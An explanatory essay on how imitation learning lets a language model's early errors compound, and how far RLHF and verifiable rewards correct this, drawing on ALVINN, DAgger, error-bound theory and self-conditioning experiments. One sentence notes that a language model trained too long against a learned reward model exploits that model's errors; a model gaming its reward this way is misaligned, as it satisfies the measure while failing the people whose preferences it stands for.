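# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a correction for imitation-learning drift in language models: what it fixes and what it does not

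## What does it mean to train a language model by imitation?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model according to people's judgements of what it writes. Developers apply it after the model has already learned grammar, style and most of its knowledge by imitating other people's text. A known weakness of imitation is that the model practises only on text written by others but must continue from its own text once in use, so a mistake early in an answer becomes part of the text on which the rest of the answer depends. Engineers who taught a van to steer by copying a human driver ran into the same problem in the late 1980s.

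### The language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until a special end token comes up or the text reaches a length limit. A one-word reply and a long computer program both come out of this loop. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

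$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, describe any system that acts step by step using three terms. The state is the situation at a given moment, the action is what the system does, and the policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) apply these terms to text in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. The language model is the policy, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the end of the text to form the new state.

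The translation from driving to text is exact. When a language model answers a single question, it produces every token in the state except the question itself, so nothing outside the model disturbs the state the way a wet road can make a van slide however well the driver steers. The basic loop also has no way to delete tokens. The model can write "no, that was wrong", but the wrong words stay in the text, and every later token depends on them.

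### Pretraining and fine-tuning as behaviour cloning

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model over a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and at each position adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The penalty at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6.

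Training a language model by imitation is ordinary supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its answer. When the examples record what an expert did in a series of situations, the method is called behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Pretraining fits that description, with human authors as the expert. Arora and colleagues show that the two also match mathematically. They measure the model's error in a given state by comparing the log probabilities that the expert and the model assign to the next token, so the error is zero when the model matches the expert. With this measure, the behaviour-cloning loss differs from the usual language-modelling loss only by a constant, so minimising either produces the same model.

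The web is not always an expert worth imitating, though. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model that received the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a string of dated items like those that fill web pages. By the standard of its training this was not much of an error, since web pages do run on like that, but nobody asking a question wants to read such a continuation.

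The usual remedy is more imitation, using better examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training the pretrained model on sample requests paired with good responses. They use the same loss function but normally apply it only to the response tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict what users ask. By Lambert's account, the recipe that OpenAI set with its InstructGPT model in 2022 used around 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used around a million, most of them generated by other language models. The method is still behaviour cloning, though the expert being imitated is now often another model.

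So RLHF has at least two problems to address. One is that the model imitates the wrong sort of text, which better examples do much to fix. The other is that the model imitates the right sort of text imperfectly, and its errors then lead to contexts that the examples don't cover.

### ALVINN and the edge of the road

The second complaint is easier to see in driving than in text. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and readings from a laser range finder, and put out a steering direction. It was first trained on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads from a variety of positions. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

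Artificial road images were slow to make and never quite matched real ones. A network trained on gently curving artificial roads had trouble with sharp bends on real roads. The next version was a nearly pure example of behaviour cloning. It learned from a human driver, with the camera image as the input and the driver's current steering direction as the correct output.

Recordings of a competent driver contain no pictures of the road from its edge and no examples of steering back, because the driver stays in the middle. A network that copies the driver almost perfectly will still stray now and then, and nothing in its training covers what to do next. Pomerleau warned in his 1989 paper that the network needs examples of recovering from mistakes as well as of accurate driving.

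Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a way to train the network to return to the middle of the road while the driver stays there. Having the driver swerve on purpose would be dangerous in traffic, and somebody would have to switch the learning off while the van headed for the verge and on again as it returned, or the network would learn to swerve too. Instead, software produced 14 more images from every camera image, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres from its true position. The software also altered the driver's steering direction for each shifted image, to allow for the extra distance from the centre. About five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour was enough training. The network then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's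 top speed, including on stretches of road it had not encountered before.

Shifting the picture sideways worked because Pomerleau knew in advance which error to expect, and simple geometry gave the right response to it. The method failed when either condition was missing. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network easily learned to drive the road in one direction, but in the other it swerved from side to side because it had come to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left. Shifting the training pictures would still have left the ditch on the right side of the road.

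### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

Teacher forcing trains a language model to predict each next word of a text from the words the author actually wrote, regardless of what the model would have written. Suppose the training text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which". After "is", the model might put most of its probability on "Sydney". The procedure penalizes the model for this error, then has it predict what follows "The capital of Australia is Canberra". When the model is in use, its own output becomes part of the text it continues, so if it produces "Sydney", it has to continue from "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

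The difference takes one symbol to write down. Let $\ell(s)$ stand for the model's error in state $s$, let $T$ be the number of tokens, and let $d^t$ be the distribution of states at step $t$, meaning how often each possible text so far turns up at that point. Training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{t}_{\text{expert}}}\left[\ell(s)\right]$$

while what matters to a user is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{t}_{\text{model}}}\left[\ell(s)\right]$$

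Both lines use the same model and the same measure of error. They differ only in that the expert produced the states in the first line and the model produces them in the second. A small first sum does not guarantee a small second sum, and the gap between them can widen as the text gets longer.

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on human-written contexts and generating from the model's own earlier output. Arora and colleagues trace the definition to work by Ranzato and colleagues in 2016. Exposure bias may cause drift, in which errors lead the model into contexts unlike its training data, where it errs more often. Exposure bias comes from the training procedure and is present whenever developers use teacher forcing, but researchers have to measure how much drift it causes in a given model.

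The gap remains when the expert is a machine instead of a human. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training software agents to use websites by copying a stronger model, describes the same problem: the student trains on states the teacher reached, but in use it faces states it reached itself. Step-by-step reasoning may make the problem worse. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that SFT treats every example as an expert's work and so implicitly teaches the model that all the steps before the current one are correct. A model trained this way has little reason to stop halfway through a calculation and go back.

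Unlike ALVINN's recordings, web text shows people making mistakes, contradicting one another and posting corrections. This helps because a pretrained model has trained on some examples of recovery, whereas a tidy set of expert answers for SFT may contain hardly any.

Developers can also deliberately add examples of recovery to the training data, much as Pomerleau did. For the language model *Motif 3* (2026), developers used a preliminary fine-tuned model to find the decisions at which attempts at multi-step tasks tended to fail. They generated related cases, obtained corrected actions or continuations given everything that had happened up to that point, and added these to the final model's fine-tuning data. Pomerleau could use geometry to produce 14 corrected examples per image with almost no effort, but there is no formula for the right way to continue a paragraph that has gone wrong, so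 a person or another model has to write the continuation.

### Human ratings and verifiable rewards

In RLHF, people compare responses that the model has written and choose the better one, which demands less of them than writing responses themselves. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to predict how highly people would rate any given response. They then have the language model write new responses and adjust it to make the kinds of response with high predicted ratings more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting version.

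The attraction for anyone worried about exposure bias is obvious: the model now trains on text of its own making, mistakes included.

But the same is true of a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and confusing the two leads to bad inferences. In RLVR, a program rather than a person checks each response, for instance by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, dates the name to that project in autumn 2024 and credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with popularizing the method through its R1 model.

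RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) use largely the same training algorithms but different rewards. RLVR checks the final answer, and because that check is hard to fool, developers can train against it for a long time. Lambert reports RLVR runs that go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, and notes that many developers have dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model. RLHF uses a reward model that estimates human preferences, and a language model that trains against it for too long starts to exploit the errors in that estimate. But people can at least try to judge whether a letter of condolence is tactful, which no program can check. In current practice, developers use RLHF mostly to shape style, tone and manner, and RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming.

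Popular accounts often credit reinforcement learning as a whole with correcting the drift caused by imitation. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), a good introduction for general readers, argues that reinforcement learning was essential to OpenAI's o1 because the model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and under pure imitation errors would have accumulated over that length. That may well be right, but the article goes on to describe DeepSeek's training on mathematics and programming problems with answers that software can check. This is evidence about verifiable rewards, and separate evidence is needed to show whether human ratings do the same for a long conversation or an essay. Finished models seldom provide that evidence because their developers tend to use both methods. The last stage of training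 for DeepSeek's R1, for example, combined verifiable rewards with reward models of human preference.

RLHF sits between SFT and RLVR, which narrows the question to which failures of imitation human ratings repair and which remain. Ratings probably repair some and leave others. Raters see the model's own mistakes, which recordings of experts don't contain. But they see only the mistakes the model makes on prompts someone thought to include, and they can mark down only the ones they notice.

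## Why can an imitator's small errors grow into large ones?

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that in the worst case an imitator's total error can grow with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long may produce a hundred times as much error. Much of the later theory is about when this worst case happens. Language models meet some of the conditions that rule it out, but probably not all of them.

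### The quadratic bound

Suppose a learner copies an expert over a task of $T$ steps. For simplicity, assume the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. When tested on recordings of the expert, the learner picks a different action with average probability $\varepsilon$ per step. The loss is 0 for a good step and at most 1 for a bad one.

In ordinary supervised learning, a wrong answer does not affect the next question. If a program misreads postcodes at a rate of $\varepsilon$, misreading one does not make it more likely to misread the next, so it makes about $T\varepsilon$ errors over $T$ envelopes.

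An imitator is in that position only until its first error. Up to then it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in states that the expert visits, and the measured error rate applies. After the first error, the learner may be in a state that appears nowhere in the recordings, and the only safe assumption is that every remaining step goes wrong. Write $\varepsilon_t$ for the error rate at step $t$ on the expert's states. The probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, and that error can spoil at most $T-t+1$ steps, counting its own. Adding up over the whole task gives

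$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;\varepsilon T^2$$

A longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first error and leaves more later steps that the error can disrupt.

A cleverer proof could not remove the square, because on some problems the cost really does grow that way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006. The learner there predicts a sequence item by item after training with teacher forcing, and its expected number of mistakes is

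$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}$$

which grows in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

A smaller example shows where the damage comes from. Take a task of 100 steps and a learner that is either on track or off track. While on track, it goes off with probability 0.001 at each step, and every step off track is a bad one. If it can never get back, the probability that it is off track at step $t$ is $1-0.999^t$, and the expected number of bad steps is

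$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)\approx 4.9$$

If errors did not affect later steps, the expected number of bad steps would have been 0.1. The bound is 10, about twice the true figure, because it counts every error as if it spoiled all 100 steps, when the first error typically comes about halfway through.

If a learner on track goes off track with probability 0.001 at each step, and a learner off track gets back on with probability 0.5, then in the long run the learner is off track for a share $0.001/(0.001+0.5)$ of the time. That is about 0.2%, or about 0.2 bad steps in 100.

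Both learners have the same error rate on the expert's states, and both complete the whole task without an error about 90% of the time. Tests on recorded data would not show a difference between them. But after an error, the learner that cannot recover spends an average of 51 steps off track, while the one that can recover spends about two.

For this reason, Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends treating $T$ as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can do harm, rather than as the number of decisions in the task. A thousand-step task in which the effects of every mistake disappear after five steps behaves like a series of short tasks.

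### DAgger

Pomerleau's shifted camera images taught ALVINN to recover from an error that he had foreseen. Ross and colleagues proposed a method that does not require anyone to foresee the errors, because the learner makes them during training and an expert then labels them. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and developers train a first policy on the recording.
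2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included, while software records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there. The labels go into the data but do not steer the run.
4. Developers add the new labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole pool.
5. They repeat the process from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

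In early rounds the expert can also take control for a fraction of the steps, since a poor first policy may reach states that a better one would never visit. Pooling the data from all rounds also matters, because a policy trained only on the latest mistakes could lose the ability to drive down the middle of the road.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on SuperTuxKart, a racing game. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off at any point, and the game would then put it back in the centre. The learner was a linear formula that computed a steering value five times a second from the screen image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. A human player supplied the correct steering. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

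Plain behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because the human player's laps were all much alike and extra laps added no information about how to get away from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. With an earlier method of Ross and Bagnell's, which mixes several policies at random, it still fell about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

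Bagnell reports details that rule out more ordinary explanations for the failure. Behaviour cloning fell off the track three or four times per lap, however much data it was trained on. The linear formula was good enough for the task, because DAgger succeeded with the same one. The learner also predicted the expert's steering well, and its error was about as low on expert data it had not trained on, so it had not merely memorised its training laps.

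A second experiment, on Super Mario Bros., clearly showed the effect of a missing example. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned policy sometimes ran up to an obstacle and got stuck there, because the expert had never been in that position and the data didn't show how to get out of it. The iterative methods also got stuck, but during training, when the expert could label the position with the correct action.

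RLHF also lets the model make its own mistakes in training, but a rater who prefers one response to another doesn't show the model what it should have written after a mistake. A safety driver who takes the wheel of a self-driving car comes closer to giving this kind of correction, by showing the car how to recover.

### When the expert can recover and when nobody can

DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of $T$ with a number $u$ that measures recoverability. To find $u$, let the learner take one wrong action, hand control to the expert for the rest of the task, and compare the total cost with that of a run in which the expert acted throughout from the same state. The largest such difference is $u$. Ross and colleagues prove that

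$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches.

The proof replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time. A run in which the learner acts for ten steps before the expert takes over differs from one in which the learner acts for nine only in who chooses the tenth action. The learner chooses wrongly with probability $\varepsilon_{10}$, its error rate at that step, and a wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total loss. Going from a run that is all learner to one that is all expert takes $T$ such replacements, so the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\varepsilon$.

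If an expert needs two steps on average to undo an error, $u$ is about 2. With the earlier numbers, the bound is then $2\times100\times0.001=0.2$. If an error ruins every later step even if the expert takes over, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with $T^2$.

So a learner may fail to recover for two different reasons. It may have no example to copy, as when a kart is at the edge of the track and a human player would have steered back. Labels for such situations fix this problem. Recovery may also be impossible, as when the kart has already gone over the edge. Labels can't help then, and the only remedy is to make fewer of the errors that lead there.

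Errors in text can be recoverable or unrecoverable. A writer who notices a false statement in the previous paragraph can correct it in a sentence, so most slips are recoverable for a reader who only needs the final answer to be right. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a file or emails the wrong person, a written correction won't undo the action. Whether an error is recoverable also depends on what the reader requires. If the task is to output only a valid computer program, one stray token can ruin it.

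The guarantee also depends on the learner being able to imitate the expert on the states it reaches. According to Bagnell, either the pooled data become too hard for the learner to fit or one of the policies learned along the way does well.

### Behaviour cloning with log loss

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the usual reading of these results was too pessimistic about behaviour cloning, at least when it minimises log loss, the negative log probability used to train language models. Under that reading, which had prevailed for more than a decade, behaviour cloning suffers quadratic error growth that interactive methods like DAgger can avoid.

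Their main guarantee concerns a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Let $N$ be the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ the largest total reward that a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ the number of different policies that the model can represent, which the proof takes to be finite to keep things simple. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expert's reward}-\text{learner's reward}\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

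The length $T$ enters the formula only through $R$, the maximum total reward for a run. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R$ equals $T$ and the gap grows in proportion to length. If the whole run earns a single mark, as when an answer is either right or wrong, then $R$ is 1 and the gap does not grow with length. The older analysis has an extra factor of $T$ in both cases.

This result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which cannot be improved, because the two start from different places. Ross and Bagnell start from an error rate per step and ask how much harm it could do. In the worst case, each spoiled run contains only one error, so a rate of $\varepsilon$ spoils up to a fraction $T\varepsilon$ of the runs. Foster and colleagues start from the demonstrations and count spoiled runs directly.

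Counting the runs that contain any disagreement removes the mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's. A learner and a deterministic expert that start in the same place follow the same path until they first disagree, so the probability that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. Developers can therefore estimate it from the expert's recordings alone. Log loss suits this way of counting because the log probability of a run is the sum of the log probabilities of its steps, so minimising the loss maximises the probability of whole demonstrations. With $N$ demonstrations, the share of runs with a disagreement is at most proportional to $\log|\Pi|/N$, however long the runs are, and each of those runs loses at most $R$.

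Parameter sharing affects the size of $\log|\Pi|$. A language model uses the same weights to produce its first token and its thousandth, so it need not have more to learn when the text is longer. A learner with a separate policy for each of $T$ steps has $T$ times as much to learn, so its $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic growth returns.

Foster and colleagues also proved that when parameters are shared, no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better than this in general, even if every error is easy to undo. Their result counts complete demonstrations. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, showed that an interactive method can do better when individual labelled states are counted instead. Their method samples one state from each of the learner's runs for the expert to label. If such a label costs $C$ times as much as one step of an ordinary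 demonstration, the method has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning when $C$ is well below $R/u$, that is, when labels are fairly cheap and errors are easy to undo. In simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, it matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

For text, $C$ is probably high, because a person must read everything up to a given point in an essay to supply the right next word. This may be one reason developers ask people to compare whole responses.

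#### How well the assumptions fit language

Language models meet two of the conditions because they use log loss and share parameters across steps. They also choose from a fixed list of tokens, which helps limit error growth. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, like steering angles, an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless, whereas with discrete tokens the growth is at most polynomial. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that the approach of Foster and colleagues is poorly suited to continuous control because it requires the learner to match the expert more exactly than is feasible. Since an imitator can match a token exactly but will always get a steering angle slightly wrong,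 comparisons with driving can make text generation seem more prone to growing errors than it is.

Human authors, however, are not deterministic. Someone who writes the same letter twice will word it differently, and a web corpus has millions of authors. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee in which the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ instead of $1/N$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The number of demonstrations needed still doesn't depend on length when the whole run receives a single reward. When every step earns a reward, that number can grow with $T^2$, and no method avoids this in general, even if it consults the expert along the way. The growth is only linear in $T$ if no single action changes the expected outcome much in either direction.

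The most important assumption is that the model class contains the expert, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. Bagnell had called such assumptions far too strict in general, years before this result. A language model is unlikely to have any setting of its weights that matches the distribution of all the text on the web, and it is also doubtful that a small model trained to copy a large one can match it exactly.

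In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analysed what happens when no model in the class matches the true distribution exactly. They measure the squared distance between the model's distribution over whole texts and the true one. If the best model in the class is at squared distance $d$, next-token training may settle on one at about $dT$, where $T$ is the text's length in tokens, up to the maximum possible distance. No training objective that sums a loss over tokens, including those in DAgger-like methods, can guarantee better than a factor of order $T$. Other methods could avoid this growth in principle, but the one that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse requires impractical amounts of computation.

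A reward for a whole response is not a sum of losses on single tokens, so this barrier does not apply to RLHF. But the proof also gives no reason to think that RLHF overcomes the barrier.

The experiments by Foster and colleagues are consistent with this account. In each one, a neural network acted as the expert and a freshly initialised network of the same design learned from its runs, so the model class contained the expert. On Walker2d, where a stick figure learns to walk, the gap between learner and expert stayed about the same as the task grew from 50 steps to 500. The gap shrank slightly on the Atari game BeamRider and grew slightly on a simple driving game where the car had to avoid obstacles.

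Foster and colleagues' one text task was to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. A small transformer learned to copy another, the expert, and the gap between them clearly grew with length. They attribute this to the expert having to be more complex to handle longer strings, and a rough measure of its complexity did rise with length. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that their theory gives a weaker guarantee for text than the main result suggests, since longer documents may well be harder to write.

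### Is a long answer doomed?

A much simpler argument about compounding errors has had a wider audience. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, let $e$ be the probability that any given token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

which falls exponentially towards zero. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at New York University and Meta, concluded that the flaw is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he was still telling audiences in April 2026 that large language models are not the future of AI.

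Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that half of all answers would go wrong within about 70 tokens if the error rate $e$ were 1%, and within about 700 if it were 0.1%. Language models regularly write correct answers much longer than that, so either $e$ is tiny or the formula leaves something out.

Miranda lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and errors are never repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls a 2024 interview in which LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might correct itself as it goes.

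Independence is probably the least important of the three assumptions. If $e_t$ is the probability of going wrong at token $t$ given that everything so far is right, the probability of a flawless text is exactly the product of the terms $(1-e_t)$, whether or not errors are independent. This product approaches zero if $e_t$ stays constant, but it can level off above zero if $e_t$ falls fast enough as the text goes on.

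The assumption about repair matters more, and LeCun's definition of $e$ obscures it. Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney and corrects itself in the next sentence. If the answer counts as wrong from "Sydney" onwards, $e$ is the ordinary error rate per token, and the formula gives the share of answers with no errors at all, which is often not what the reader cares about. If the answer counts as correct because it ends in the right place, "Sydney" did not take it outside the set of correct answers. The formula then holds, but $e$ is the rate of errors that the model fails to repair, which may be far smaller than the error rate per token and can't be determined from it.

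The forum post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* points out that text can leave the training distribution and still be coherent and true. Nearly every long text is unlike the training data in that sense.

#### The two-rate model

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption of a constant error rate. They divide tokens into a few key ones, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a large remainder that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. With $k$ key tokens among $n$,

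$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They expect $e_{\text{non}}$ to approach zero as context accumulates, so that reliability depends on $k$. If $k$ grows with the logarithm of $n$, the probability of a correct answer falls as a power of $n$, which is much slower than exponential. If $k$ grows with the square root of $n$, the probability falls faster, but still more slowly than in LeCun's exponential decline. If $k$ stops growing, because even a book depends on a limited number of decisions, extra length eventually stops reducing the probability.

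Some tokens plausibly matter far more than others, but the model avoids exponential decay only if $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, and the evidence for that is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues rely most on a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share is fixed, $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the decay is still exponential, with a smaller exponent. With $e_{\text{key}}$ at 1% and no other errors, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct about 40% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 8,500 attempts. If $k$ were instead the square root of $n$, the longer answer would be correct 37% of the time.

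Arbuzov and colleagues also cite systems that compress 99% of a model's context with little loss of accuracy. This shows that a model can do some tasks with a small part of what it has read, but not that few of the tokens it writes are critical. They acknowledge that their work is a synthesis and that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

They describe something closer to drift after a key error. A wrong choice at a key token moves the model into a different region of meaning, and later tokens are consistent with that choice, so the text is fluent but false. The formula has no term for this because it gives only the probability that no key error occurs.

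#### Constant errors, rising errors and recovery

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different processes as the same. The table compares learners that all have an error rate of 0.1% before their first error and differ only in what happens afterwards.

| After the first error | Expected bad steps in 100 | Expected bad steps in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate stays at 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.0 |
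| The error rate rises to 1% and stays there | 0.14 | 4.3 |
| Every later step is bad | 4.9 | 368 |
| Steps are bad until the learner recovers, with probability 0.5 at each step | 0.20 | 2.0 |

In every row, the probability of a run with no bad steps is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. LeCun's formula describes this probability, which is the same whether or not the learner drifts. Even without drift, when the thousandth token is no more likely to be wrong than the first, a constant error rate makes long answers less likely to be flawless.

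Drift occurs when the error rate rises after a mistake. Over 100 steps, even a tenfold rise has little effect, because most runs contain no error to trigger it and the rest have few steps left after one. Over 1,000 steps, it more than quadruples the number of bad steps. If the model can recover, a 10,000-step task has only about ten times as many bad steps as a 1,000-step task, even though each error briefly makes further errors much more likely.

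A falling success rate on longer tasks is therefore weak evidence of drift, and a low error rate on human-written text is weak evidence against it. To find out which row a language model belongs in, researchers have to put errors into its context and measure how often it then makes another error.

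## Do language models drift in this way?

Language models make more mistakes after their own mistakes, at least when they answer without reasoning first. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by planting wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier work. Larger models were still affected, but models trained to reason before answering were not, at least on that task. The evidence from ordinary conversations is harder to interpret, because a long chat can also go wrong when the text is long, when the user's request arrives in pieces, or when the model faithfully continues text that was bad to begin with.

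### GPT-2 and the size of the effect

Early measurements used GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Arora and colleagues needed an expert that could give the probability of every possible next token in any context. No human author can do this, so they fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and treated it as the expert. They then gave the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, the first 50 tokens of 20,000 passages and had it write continuations of up to 512 tokens.

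Arora and colleagues found that the total error in a passage grew almost in proportion to the square of its length, which they present as confirmation of the quadratic theory. But the build-up was modest. When the model always chose the most probable token, it accumulated about 61% more error than it would have without any build-up. In the worst case under Ross and Bagnell's bound, texts of this length would have several hundred times as much error as they would without build-up.

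In 2019, He and colleagues questioned whether exposure bias did much harm, and found that models partly recover on their own from a bad context. An excess of 61% is consistent with partial recovery, since the theory allows an excess of several hundredfold.

Excess error tended to rise with repetition. When the program always took the most probable token, about 90% of the four-token sequences in the output were repeats. When it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, repeats fell to 19% and excess error to 39%. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and settles on the most probable one, was an exception. It produced more excess error than either method (70%) but slightly less repetition than always taking the top token. The model was the same in all three cases, so much of the excess error and repetition came from how the program selected tokens. The stand-in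 expert is also a weak point, because its training text contained few sentences that repeat twenty times over, so its probabilities for such text are probably poor.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task with trivial steps, so that failures would come from its length. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with only the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, and the user names them in that order, the first two answers are 12 and −18.

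They tested seven models from two open families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within the first 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result. This is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn, so the error rate probably rose in later turns.

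One wrong total makes all later totals wrong, even if the model adds perfectly from then on. To avoid counting these as new mistakes, Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, whether or not that total was right. This score also fell over successive turns. Either the growing transcript or the mistakes in it made the task harder.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and choosing what share of them were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even though the number of turns was the same. They call this second effect self-conditioning.

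Increasing model size fixed the weakness with long text but not the effect of errors in the history. Three much larger models, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Like the small models, they became steadily less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose.

The task is artificial, and real agents' mistakes are harder to score. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failures of software agents that another team had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks in a text game, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

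Self-conditioning resembles the imitation-trained kart's trouble at the edge of the track, which was missing from its training data, but the cause may be different. A transcript full of wrong sums may be familiar to a model trained on the web, and the most likely continuation may well be another wrong sum. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar, pointing out that a model learns a task from examples in its prompt by producing the most likely completion, and that larger models are better at this.

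On that account, the model drifts because it accurately imitates its own mistakes. Better prediction of human text would not help and might make the drift worse.

### What thinking changes

Developers use reinforcement learning to train some models to write out long reasoning before they reply. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3 models in this thinking mode. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many earlier answers in the history were wrong, even when all of them were.

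Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to produce the most likely continuation and more inclined to complete the task. Or the benefit may come from the format, because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns and the model works out each new turn independently. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

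Other tests in the paper give each explanation some support. When Sinha and colleagues showed a non-thinking model only the most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer because fewer old mistakes remained in its context, which favours the explanation based on format. But prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove self-conditioning, which suggests that the training matters too.

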